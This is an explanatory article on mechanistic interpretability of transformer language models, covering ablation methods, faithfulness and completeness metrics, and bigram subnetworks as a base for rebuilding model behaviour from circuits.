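# Rebuilding language-model behaviour from interpretable circuits and measuring the gap to the full model

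## Circuits, partial models and how the gap is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out the steps by which a trained neural network turns an input into an output. In language models, researchers have found circuits, which are sets of a model's parts and connections that carry out a particular function, such as continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Most of the circuits they have described cover narrow behaviours. One way to find out how much of a model's overall ability these circuits account for together is to switch everything else off and test what the circuits can do.

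Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, proposed starting with a small subnetwork that makes only the simplest next-word predictions, then adding back understood circuits one at a time. The remaining performance gap between the rebuilt model and the full model then gives the field a concrete target.

A partial model is a model run with only chosen parts active. Its score depends heavily on how researchers switch off the other parts and on what they count as a score of zero.

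### What a transformer computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it computes a probability for each vocabulary entry being the next token, $x_{n+1}$. To generate text, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's millions or billions of numerical parameters so that the model assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text.

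Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic in a compact form that leaves aside details such as layer normalisation. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. Each position in the text then carries its own vector through the layers, and every layer adds two things to it:

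$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and $f_i^l$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer). Researchers call the running sum $h_i^l$ the residual stream. Every part of the model reads from this sum and adds its output to it, so it makes sense to ask what happens when one contribution is removed.

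Attention heads move information between positions. For position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $A_{ij}$, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs a weighted average

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

where the matrix $W_V$ determines what the head carries over. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector at position $i$ with a "key" vector at each position $j$. An MLP layer, by contrast, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (these are the neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size.

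After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Much of the circuit literature concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and about 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

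Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as heads, MLP layers or single neurons. An edge joins two nodes when one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. Formally, a circuit is a subgraph that carries out a particular behaviour. A standard small example is the induction circuit, which needs only two heads. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later repeats "Mr D". At "urs", an early head writes to the residual stream that this token follows "D". At the second "D", a later head finds this information and raises the logit of "urs".

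Chang and Bergen use the word "subnetwork" for something looser than a circuit. It is a subset of parameters that produces a behaviour but need not divide into heads and layers with known intermediate steps. The distinction matters for rebuilding behaviour because a partial model can perform well even when nobody can explain how it works.

### Switching a part off

Ablation means removing a part's contribution while the rest of the model runs as before. Something has to replace the part's output, and researchers have used several kinds of replacement.

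Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value. If a head's output stays near some constant, later parts of the model may have come to depend on that constant during training, and removing it disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the information the head carried. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

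Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and then break off just before naming the person to whom John gives something. The model should supply "Mary", the indirect object. Their reference set consisted of sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. A head's average over that set still carries the information that a name belongs at a certain place, but not which name. They averaged separately within each template so that the grammatical role of each position stayed fixed.

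In resample ablation, researchers run the model on a different input, save the part's output there and paste it into the current run. (The general technique of pasting in saved values is called activation patching.) The pasted value is one the part really produces, whereas a mean may not be. Rai and colleagues relay the example of a part whose outputs lie on a circle, so their mean lies at the centre, where no real output falls. Replacing the part's output with that mean gives later layers a value unlike any from training, and performance may drop more because the value is unusual than because the part is missing.

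*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the optimal ablation of a part as replacing it with the constant $a^*$ that gives the model the lowest loss. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average over constants, and at least one constant must do as well as that average. Any extra loss from zero, mean or random replacement is therefore "spoofing", meaning harm from misleading values rather than missing information. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, but gradient descent finds good approximations.

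In a partial model, these choices determine how much information the circuit receives from the rest of the model. When researchers mean-ablate everything outside a circuit, the ablated components still supply average activations from the reference texts, including much grammatical information that the circuit never computed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, regard this as desirable for isolating a narrow task, since it lets researchers ignore generic language processing. But it is a concern for anyone hoping to rebuild a whole model, because generic processing is part of what they need to explain.

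Researchers must also decide whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that the measured accuracy of a circuit defined as a list of edges can rise by up to 85 percentage points if the test keeps every outgoing connection of each included node. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used exactly the same method.

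### Taking a circuit out, or adding it to almost nothing

Researchers most often check a circuit by ablating it, leaving the rest of the model running, and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the circuit was necessary for the behaviour.

A circuit can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to produce it. Inside a full model, the circuit may read features computed by dozens of other parts, and removing the circuit doesn't show how much it depends on them. To test sufficiency, researchers have to remove those other parts first. They start from a minimal subnetwork whose behaviour they already understand, add the circuit and check whether the target behaviour appears.

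Chang and Bergen put this in symbols. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $M_{\min}$ the minimal subnetwork. If $M_{\min}$ performs some simple behaviour $f_0$ and $C$ supposedly performs $f_1$, then $M_{\min} \cup C$ should perform $f_0 + f_1$. They note that this requires a well-defined way to "add" the two behaviours, which not every pair has. In practice, a circuit can be necessary but not sufficient if it performs only one step of a longer computation, or sufficient but not necessary if another part of the model does the same work and takes over when the circuit is removed.

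A third experiment looks like a sufficiency test but is weaker. Researchers run the full model on a corrupted input, paste in one part's saved output from the clean input and see whether the right answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and the reverse, pasting corrupted values into a clean run, noising. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the mixture into a higher logit for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both embeddings are necessary, but denoising the neuron alone restores the answer.

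Yet the neuron could not have produced the answer alone. The researchers pasted in its value from a clean run of the whole model, so that value already reflected the head's output. Restoring a late part of the network also brings in the results of earlier computation. The neuron was sufficient to restore the output, which is a much easier standard to meet than being sufficient when added to a minimal subnetwork.

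Noising and denoising also give different results depending on how parts combine. Suppose a behaviour needs both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour, and denoising one restores it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set of connections whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. A search for small circuits will therefore return different parts depending on which property it optimises, and a circuit found correctly by one test can fail the other.

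Most earlier work used an empty minimal subnetwork, with every part of the graph ablated. Chang and Bergen object that this does not address how circuits build on one another. They want a starting point that makes a definite, easily understood prediction for every possible input, and they propose bigram prediction, which guesses the next token from the current token alone. The subnetwork that does this is very sparse, so a circuit added to it has few opaque features to rely on.

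A circuit said to be "running alone" may still have much of the model running with it. Wang and colleagues, for example, ablated attention heads outside their circuit but left all the MLP layers running.

### Measures of the gap

The measure closest to what a language model trains on is cross-entropy loss, the average surprise at the real next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(w_i \mid w_{1},\dots,w_{i-1})$$

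Loss computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A loss of 3.2 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) is $e^{-3.2}$, or about 4%. At 4.2 nats it is about 1.5%. The performance gap is $L_{\text{partial}} - L_{\text{full}}$, and each nat of gap divides the typical probability by about 2.7.

Two models can have the same loss while making different predictions, one better on names and the other on punctuation, say. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the predictions directly. At a given position, with $P_M$ for the full model's distribution and $P_C$ for the partial model's, it is

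$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_{v} P_M(v)\,\ln\frac{P_M(v)}{P_C(v)}$$

summed over the vocabulary, and researchers then average over positions. It is zero only when the distributions match exactly. If the test text came from the full model itself, the expected loss gap and the average KL divergence would be the same number. On human-written text they separate, and a partial model could even have a slightly lower loss than the full model on some texts while its KL divergence stayed well above zero. KL divergence is therefore the better measure when the aim is to copy the model, mistakes included. Heimersheim and Nanda note the cost: it also registers many differences that nobody studying a particular task cares about.

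For a narrow task with one right and one wrong answer, researchers often use the logit difference, $z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{incorrect}}$. Miller and colleagues write the share that a partial model recovers as

$$\frac{z^{C}_{\text{correct}} - z^{C}_{\text{incorrect}}}{z^{M}_{\text{correct}} - z^{M}_{\text{incorrect}}} \times 100$$

where the superscript $C$ marks the partial model and $M$ the full one. On the indirect-object sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. Their circuit fell short by 0.46, or 13%, and so recovered 87%. Because a logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the circuit's 3.10 to about 22 to 1.

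*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect parts that push against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most among the common choices. Parts of a transformer add to the residual stream, so their effects on the logits roughly add too, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference ignores anything that raises both names' logits equally, so a partial model could score 100% and still rank "the" above either name. It can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, which may happen when an ablation damages the model indiscriminately.

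Top-1 agreement, which is cruder and easier to explain, is the share of positions at which the partial model and the full model have the same most probable token. Top-1 accuracy is the share at which the most probable token is the correct one. All-or-nothing measures like these miss changes that fall short of a threshold and exaggerate those that cross it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using them to find circuits but consider them reasonable for confirming one, since whether the model gets the answer right is in some sense what people care about.

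Chang and Bergen use yet another measure, the surprisal correlation. The surprisal of a token is its individual loss, $-\ln P(w_i)$, and the measure is the ordinary Pearson correlation $r$ between two models' surprisals over the same tokens:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(t_i-\bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}$$

They find that surprisal correlation is easier to compare across models than raw loss and takes less compute. But correlation ignores any constant shift or change of scale. If every surprisal in a partial model were one and a half times the full model's plus one nat, $r$ would be 1 even though the loss gap would be large. The meaning of $r$ also depends on which two models are compared. Chang and Bergen compare their bigram subnetwork with bigram statistics, so a high $r$ there is not evidence that the subnetwork is close to the full model.

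### Scores that run from 0 to 1

To compare results across tasks, researchers usually rescale a measure between two reference points. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define normalised faithfulness as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is whatever measure they have chosen, averaged over a dataset, $m(C)$ is its value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\emptyset)$ is its value with every part of the graph ablated. That last value is the floor, the stripped-down model that counts as zero. The companion score uses the same formula on the complement, meaning the full model with the circuit taken out:

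$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) state that a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. "Completeness" is an unfortunate name, since a lower score means a more complete circuit.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the parts outside the circuit suppress the behaviour on balance, because ablating them makes the answer stronger than in the full model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts, with an average faithfulness of 1.01. For some of those prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but ablating it from the full model left much of the target token's probability in place, which suggests that other pathways support the same token. In these cases, good completeness required a larger circuit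 than good faithfulness did.

Whether 1.3 is a better score than 1.0 depends on the purpose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that the word faithfulness had been covering two goals. One is to find parts that help with a task, the other to find every part with a strong effect, helpful or harmful. They give each goal its own score. With $f(C_k)$ for the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the model's edges,

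$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) should be near 0. A circuit with faithfulness 1.3 improves the CPR but worsens the CMD. Both integrals are approximated from ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, which avoids judging a method by one arbitrary size. CMD is the relevant measure for rebuilding a model as it is, because leaving out the inhibiting parts can raise a partial model's CPR while making it a worse copy.

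### Completeness under every removal

The two normalised scores are fairly weak evidence that a circuit contains everything relevant. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which suffices for the task. A researcher who finds only one will still measure perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found a similar redundancy in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads perform a function only when the heads that normally perform it are removed.

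Their answer was a stricter test. Write $F$ for the average logit difference. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, researchers should remove $K$ from the circuit and also from the full model, and the two damaged systems should still perform alike:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

In the example with duplicates, taking $K = C_1$ shows that the circuit omits $C_2$. Removing $C_1$ leaves the circuit empty and unable to do the task, but the full model can still do it with $C_2$.

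The simpler scores cover only the two extreme cases of this test and don't check the choices of $K$ in between. When $K$ is empty, the expression compares the intact circuit with the intact model, which is faithfulness. When $K$ is the whole circuit, it compares the floor with the model minus the circuit, which is the numerator of the normalised completeness score.

A set of $n$ parts has $2^n$ subsets. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, so even if each head is treated as a single unit, there are about 67 million choices of $K$, and each requires two averages over a dataset. A circuit of 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a sample. Random subsets and subsets made up of one type of head produced small discrepancies, which suggested that the circuit was complete. A greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one by one to make the discrepancy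 as large as possible, then found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. Small discrepancies in a sample are therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete, because the sample can miss rare subsets with large discrepancies.

Later researchers mostly stopped testing intermediate subsets. Chen and colleagues, following several earlier groups, judge completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model and measuring how far performance falls. Chang and Bergen use necessity and sufficiency, which are weaker criteria but can be checked in practice. They acknowledge that their bigram subnetworks may not be complete, because other parameters might be able to produce the same predictions. These weaker criteria seem reasonable for a building block, where one working copy is enough, but less adequate for a claim to have found everything in the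 model that produces some behaviour.

### The choice of floor

When the measure $m$ is a loss, the normalised faithfulness formula becomes the "share of loss recovered":

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{partial}}}{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{full}}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{partial}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

In the right-hand form, the numerator is the performance gap, which does not depend on the floor. The denominator grows as the floor gets worse, so a bad enough floor can push the share for any partial model arbitrarily close to 100%.

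An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of floor can change the fraction of loss recovered. A full model has a loss of 3.2 nats and a partial model has a loss of 4.2, so the gap is 1 nat. With every part mean-ablated, the loss is 8.0. A bigram subnetwork of the same model has a loss of 5.4. Against the mean-ablated floor, the partial model recovers $(8.0-4.2)/(8.0-3.2) = 3.8/4.8$, or 79%. Against the bigram floor, it recovers $(5.4-4.2)/(5.4-3.2) = 1.2/2.2$, or 55%.

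The table adds a deliberately bad floor of 12 nats, such as zero ablation might produce, and a second partial model containing only the bigram subnetwork. All the table's figures are invented.

| Floor | Loss of the floor (nats) | Partial model at 4.2 nats | Bigram subnetwork alone, at 5.4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablated | 12.0 | 89% | 75% |
| Mean-ablated | 8.0 | 79% | 54% |
| Bigram | 5.4 | 55% | 0% |

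The last column is the most worrying because a model that predicts each token from the previous token alone gets credit for more than half of the full model's performance against a mean-ablated floor. Most of the 79% in the first comparison is therefore credit for word-pair statistics, and only the remainder reflects interesting circuits. The bigram floor removes that credit, which is a good reason to use it to measure what the added circuits contribute.

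The lower score is not always the more accurate one. On a narrow task, a mean-ablated floor has a clear meaning. Marks and colleagues describe it as the model's "prior" performance, what it can do with information about the task in general but none about the specific input. That is the natural zero for a test of whether a verb should be singular or plural. The logit-difference formula of Miller and colleagues has no explicit floor, so it in effect assumes one where the model has no preference between the two answers. Readers need to know the floor in every case, and preferably the raw losses, from which they can recompute the share.

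### Loss as a share of training compute

Some researchers measure the gap without a floor, by estimating how much worse a fully trained�model would have to be to have the same loss as the one with the substituted part. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) did this for GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few units chosen from a very large set, in the hope that each unit stands for one recognisable concept. The researchers used an autoencoder with 16 million units and substituted its output for the residual stream at a single point, about five-sixths of the way through the model.

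The substitution scored 98.2% against a zero-ablation baseline, but the resulting loss was what a language model would reach with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Zeroing the whole residual stream damages the model so much that almost any substitute scores well by comparison.

The conversion works through a scaling curve. Researchers train a series of models of the same design with increasing amounts of compute $T$ (the number of arithmetic operations in training), record the loss of each and fit a curve. A common shape is

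$$L(T) = L_\infty + a\,T^{-b}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, since text is never fully predictable, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. They then read off the compute at which the curve passes through the partial model's loss. Dividing by the full model's compute gives

$$\frac{T_{\text{partial}}}{T_{\text{full}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{full}} - L_\infty}{L_{\text{partial}} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/b}$$

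Because $b$ is typically small, the exponent $1/b$ is large, and modest differences in loss correspond to big differences in compute. With the invented values $L_\infty = 1.7$ and $b = 0.15$, the partial model at 4.2 nats matches a model with about 3% of the full model's compute. A better partial model, at 3.4 nats, recovers 96% of the loss against the mean-ablated floor but matches a model with only 43% of the full model's compute.

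This makes compute equivalence a useful corrective at the upper end of the scale, where recovered shares cluster in the high nineties and can make the work look nearly done. However, it requires a series of comparable models, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial system, and the result is sensitive to the fitted values of $L_\infty$ and $b$. It also translates only the average loss. A partial model with the same loss as a smaller model may behave differently from it, doing very well on the texts its circuits cover and failing badly on the rest.

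## Bigram subnetworks as a starting point

Chang and Bergen start from bigram prediction because it works for any text. The indirect-object circuit is unsuitable as a base because it makes no prediction for most sentences. Bigram prediction gives each current token $w_{i-1}$ a distribution $P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$ over next tokens, which can be estimated by counting neighbouring pairs in a large body of text. Predicting every token from its overall frequency would be simpler, but it would ignore the input.

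Training dynamics also gave some reason to expect bigram predictions inside trained models. Early in training, a language model's predictions come to resemble bigram statistics, then diverge from them as the model learns to use more context.

They define a bigram subnetwork as a set of parameters that mimics the bigram distribution when every other parameter is zero. They zero individual weights rather than the outputs of whole heads or layers. They searched for these subnetworks in GPT-2 models of up to 774 million parameters and in models of up to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI.

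### Continuous sparsification

The search can keep or drop each of about 805 million weights in Pythia 1B, which gives roughly $2^{805{,}000{,}000}$ possible subnetworks, far too many to try one by one. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, found a way to search by gradient descent. To shrink image classifiers, they trained a network's weights while learning which ones to keep. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, froze the weights and learned only which ones to keep, so the method can be used to study a model that has already been trained. Chang and Bergen use this version.

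Each weight $w_k$ gets one extra number $s_k$, which can take any real value. A sigmoid function squeezes it into a mask value between 0 and 1:

$$M_k = \sigma(\beta s_k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s_k}}$$

The masked model runs with $M_k w_k$ in place of $w_k$. Every $s_k$ starts at 0, so every weight starts at half strength, and gradient descent then adjusts the $s_k$ to reduce

$$\text{Loss}(M,x) = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x),\ \text{MaskedModel}_M(x)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

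The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the bigram distribution $P(x)$. The second penalizes keeping weights, and equals the average mask value multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 100$, keeping every weight would add 100 nats to the loss, while keeping 0.17% of them adds 0.17 nats. A weight therefore tends to survive only if dropping it would increase the first term by more than it reduces the second.

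The constant $\beta$ is an inverse temperature that controls how sharply the mask separates weights to keep from weights to drop. Chang and Bergen divide the temperature by 1.001 at every training step, which multiplies $\beta$ by the same factor. If $\beta$ starts at 1, as it does in Savarese and colleagues' version, two weights with $s_k = 0.05$ and $s_k = -0.05$ start with similar mask values of 0.51 and 0.49. After 5,000 steps, $\beta$ is about 148 and their mask values are 0.9994 and 0.0006.

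Making the mask binary gradually lets gradient descent train it without the noise of random masks. Gradient descent couldn't train a mask that was strictly on-off from the start, because the slope of a step function is zero wherever it is defined. Other methods draw a random on-off mask at each step, but this makes the model's output vary between passes and the gradient estimates noisy.

Training stops when the number of mask values between 0.1 and 0.9 is less than 1% of the number above 0.9. Rounding the mask to zeros and ones then changes very little. Training takes 5,000 to 10,000 steps, or four to twelve hours on a single graphics card. Chang and Bergen repeated it for eight values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,000.

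The mask does not cover the token embeddings, the unembedding or the layer-normalisation parameters, which all stay in place. In Pythia 1B, these parameters total roughly 200 million, a fifth of the model. The percentages below exclude them.

### What the subnetworks reproduce

In all eight models that Chang and Bergen tested, the best subnetwork's surprisals had a correlation above 0.95 with bigram surprisals. For several of the models, they also chose a much sparser subnetwork to study more closely. The table gives four of these.

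| Model | Full model, $r$ with bigrams | Best subnetwork, $r$ | Weights kept in the sparse subnetwork | Sparse subnetwork, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 7.2 million (8.5%) | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 1.4 million (0.17%) | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.90 million (1.1%) | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.73 million (0.10%) | 0.946 |

The correlation stops improving at roughly 10 million active weights whatever the size of the model, so the bigram subnetwork takes up a smaller share of a larger model. With no sparsity penalty, most subnetworks keep about half the weights, because the loss doesn't push a useless weight in either direction and it is about as likely to be kept as removed. The share kept therefore doesn't show how many weights bigram prediction needs.

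A correlation of 0.959 is high enough to call the behaviour bigram-like, though it leaves about 8% of the variance in surprisal unexplained. Text sampled from the Pythia 1B subnetwork also fits this description. It includes runs such as "the best way to see the best way to the same time", which makes no sense as a whole even though each pair of adjacent words is plausible. Chang and Bergen do not report the loss of these subnetworks in nats alongside the loss of the full models. That comparison would be needed to track how far added circuits shrink the gap.

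The largest group of surviving weights is in the first MLP layer. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, MLP layers hold 82.1% of the subnetwork and attention layers hold the other 17.9%. Most of the attention weights are in the matrices that determine what information a head carries over, and only 6.3 percentage points are in those that determine which tokens it attends to. That makes sense, since a bigram prediction doesn't depend on earlier tokens.

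The full Pythia 1B most resembles a bigram model early in training, but the subnetworks found in its checkpoints keep improving for more than 2,000 further steps and peak at around step 4,000. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights can reach a correlation of 0.949 at that point, but only 0.919 by the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses these weights for more nuanced predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to isolate in a small subnetwork.

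### Whether the full model depends on these weights

A mask optimised to produce bigram predictions will probably produce them, so that result alone is weak evidence about how the full model uses the weights. Chang and Bergen offer three kinds of evidence that the weights matter.

One concerns the direction of the vectors in the residual stream. A vector enters the first layer as a representation of the current token and must leave the last layer as a prediction of the next. For each layer, the researchers fitted one linear map from that layer's vectors back to the input embeddings and another forward to the final vectors, then took the median angle by which each map rotates its input. In the full GPT-2 large, the first layer increases the angle to the input from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduces the angle to the output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. Bigram subnetworks show the same early rotation.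 In Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the angle to the output falls from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees across the first layer. The rotation is much smaller in random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each matrix.

They also trained masks to copy the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible, and called the results optimal subnetworks. When very sparse, these behave more like bigram predictors than like the full model. The optimal and bigram subnetworks share 15.3 times as many weights as expected by chance in Pythia 1B, and 3.8 to 12.7 times as many in the other models. The chance figure accounts for both masks keeping more weights in the same matrices, so their shared concentration in the first MLP layer cannot explain the overlap.

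Still, 62% of Pythia 1B's bigram subnetwork lies outside an optimal subnetwork more than five times its size. Masks of this kind are often far from unique. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) reports that masks learned in GPT-2 small for the same knowledge from three random seeds shared only about 3.7% of their combined weights. A bigram subnetwork is probably one of many that could make bigram predictions.

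Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model raises the loss about as much as removing the optimal subnetwork, and sometimes more, even though the optimal subnetwork is larger in every model. GPT-2 large produces only line breaks after losing 0.10% of its weights this way. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size has almost no effect.

This is good evidence that the weights are important, but weaker evidence that they are important because they make bigram predictions. Lepori and colleagues used a stricter test on models trained to apply two rules at once, in which removing the subnetwork for one rule should impair that rule and leave the other largely intact. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls for specificity, because a circuit that turns up for every task explains little about any of them. Removing the bigram subnetwork damages everything the model does, presumably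 because later layers all need the first layer's rotation of the vectors, so bigram prediction can't be removed separately. Random weights are also a weak baseline, since most individual weights hardly matter. An equally small mask trained for an unrelated function would have been a stricter comparison.

### The same search on random weights

The result that most complicates the interpretation of the subnetworks is in the paper's appendix. Chang and Bergen kept the trained embeddings and unembedding, replaced the other weights with random ones, and ran the mask search again. They also tried fully random models, the trained embeddings with no active layer weights, and the trained embeddings joined by a single fitted linear map. The table shows the correlation with bigram surprisals in each case. The GPT-2 small here is a retrained copy.

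| What the model contains | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, masked | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Random weights, masked, with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Random weights and random embeddings, masked | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Trained embeddings, no layer weights | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings and a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

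With the embeddings in place, the bigram search does as well on random weights as on trained ones in both Pythia models, and nearly as well in GPT-2 small. It therefore fails the standard set by *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), which used learned masks to look for linguistic information in models. By that standard, a good method should succeed on the trained model and fail once its weights are reset.

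The result is plausible because choosing which random weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. Suppose a target computation needs a weight of 0.37 and the network has 20 random numbers that can be added together. These have about a million subsets, so one of them very likely adds up to nearly 0.37. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* to prove that a wide enough random attention layer contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that approximates any given attention layer of the same input size. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Their proof for whole transformers leaves out normalisation layers, but when they learned masks over randomly initialised GPT-2 models, the losses also approached those of trained models.

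Embeddings can also do a great deal when the layers are untrained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left the layers random and trained only the embeddings and unembedding. Their models reached 100% accuracy on ten-digit addition and on retrieving a value from earlier in the input, and some attention patterns in the retrieval task looked like induction heads. Chang and Bergen's control supports a similar conclusion, although its embeddings come from ordinary training and the search fits the mask to them. The 0.936 for a linear map in Pythia 1B suggests that the embeddings already hold most of the bigram information and the layers only need to align it with the unembedding.

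Chang and Bergen reply that they did not rely on correlation alone. In Pythia 1B, the embeddings alone reach a correlation of only 0.628, so the layer weights also contribute. The rotation, the overlap and the ablation damage suggest to them that the subnetworks are more than arbitrary sets of weights that happen to give the right output. They accept that one could consider continuous sparsification too strong a probe, and they do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction at some intermediate point and then refines it.

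The control doesn't undermine the ablation result, because a network with random layers has no language ability to lose and so can't explain why removing 0.17% of a trained model's weights ruins it. The other two replies are weaker because Chang and Bergen compared the subnetworks with random subsets of trained weights, not with learned masks over random weights. Any masked model that turns trained embeddings into next-token predictions has to rotate its vectors somewhere. Even in a fully random Pythia 1B, the largest group of mask weights falls in the first MLP layer, so a learned mask over random weights might well show the same early rotation. Two masks trained on the same random weights might also overlap more than chance if both produced something close to bigrams. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general problem that an effect can be large relative to chance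 and still no larger than the one the same method finds in a randomised network.

The control also has a limitation, which works in the paper's favour. All the masked models in the table come from runs without a sparsity penalty, and such masks keep around half the weights. In Pythia 1B, that gives the search hundreds of millions of weights to combine. The more impressive claim is that 1.4 million trained weights are enough for a correlation of 0.959, and the paper gives no matching figure for random weights with trained embeddings. If it took ten times as many random weights to reach that correlation, that would be decent evidence that training had built something compact. The experiment would take little compute.

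So a correlation of 0.987 isn't enough to conclude that training stored a bigram mechanism in the layers of Pythia 1B. But a base for adding circuits only needs to behave in a known way and leave the residual stream in a state that the model's other trained parts can use. Learned masks over random weights may meet the first condition, but they are useless as a base because a random model has no trained circuits to add. The rotation results make it plausible that the trained model's subnetworks meet the second condition, though only adding a circuit would test this.

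### Adding an induction circuit

The proposed test adds a circuit to the starting bigram subnetwork and checks whether the result shows the sum of their two behaviours. Chang and Bergen provide the mask for Pythia-160M in *bigram-subnetworks-pythia-160m*, as a set of arrays with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to drop. To add an attention head, a researcher changes the entries for its weights to 1 and runs the model again.

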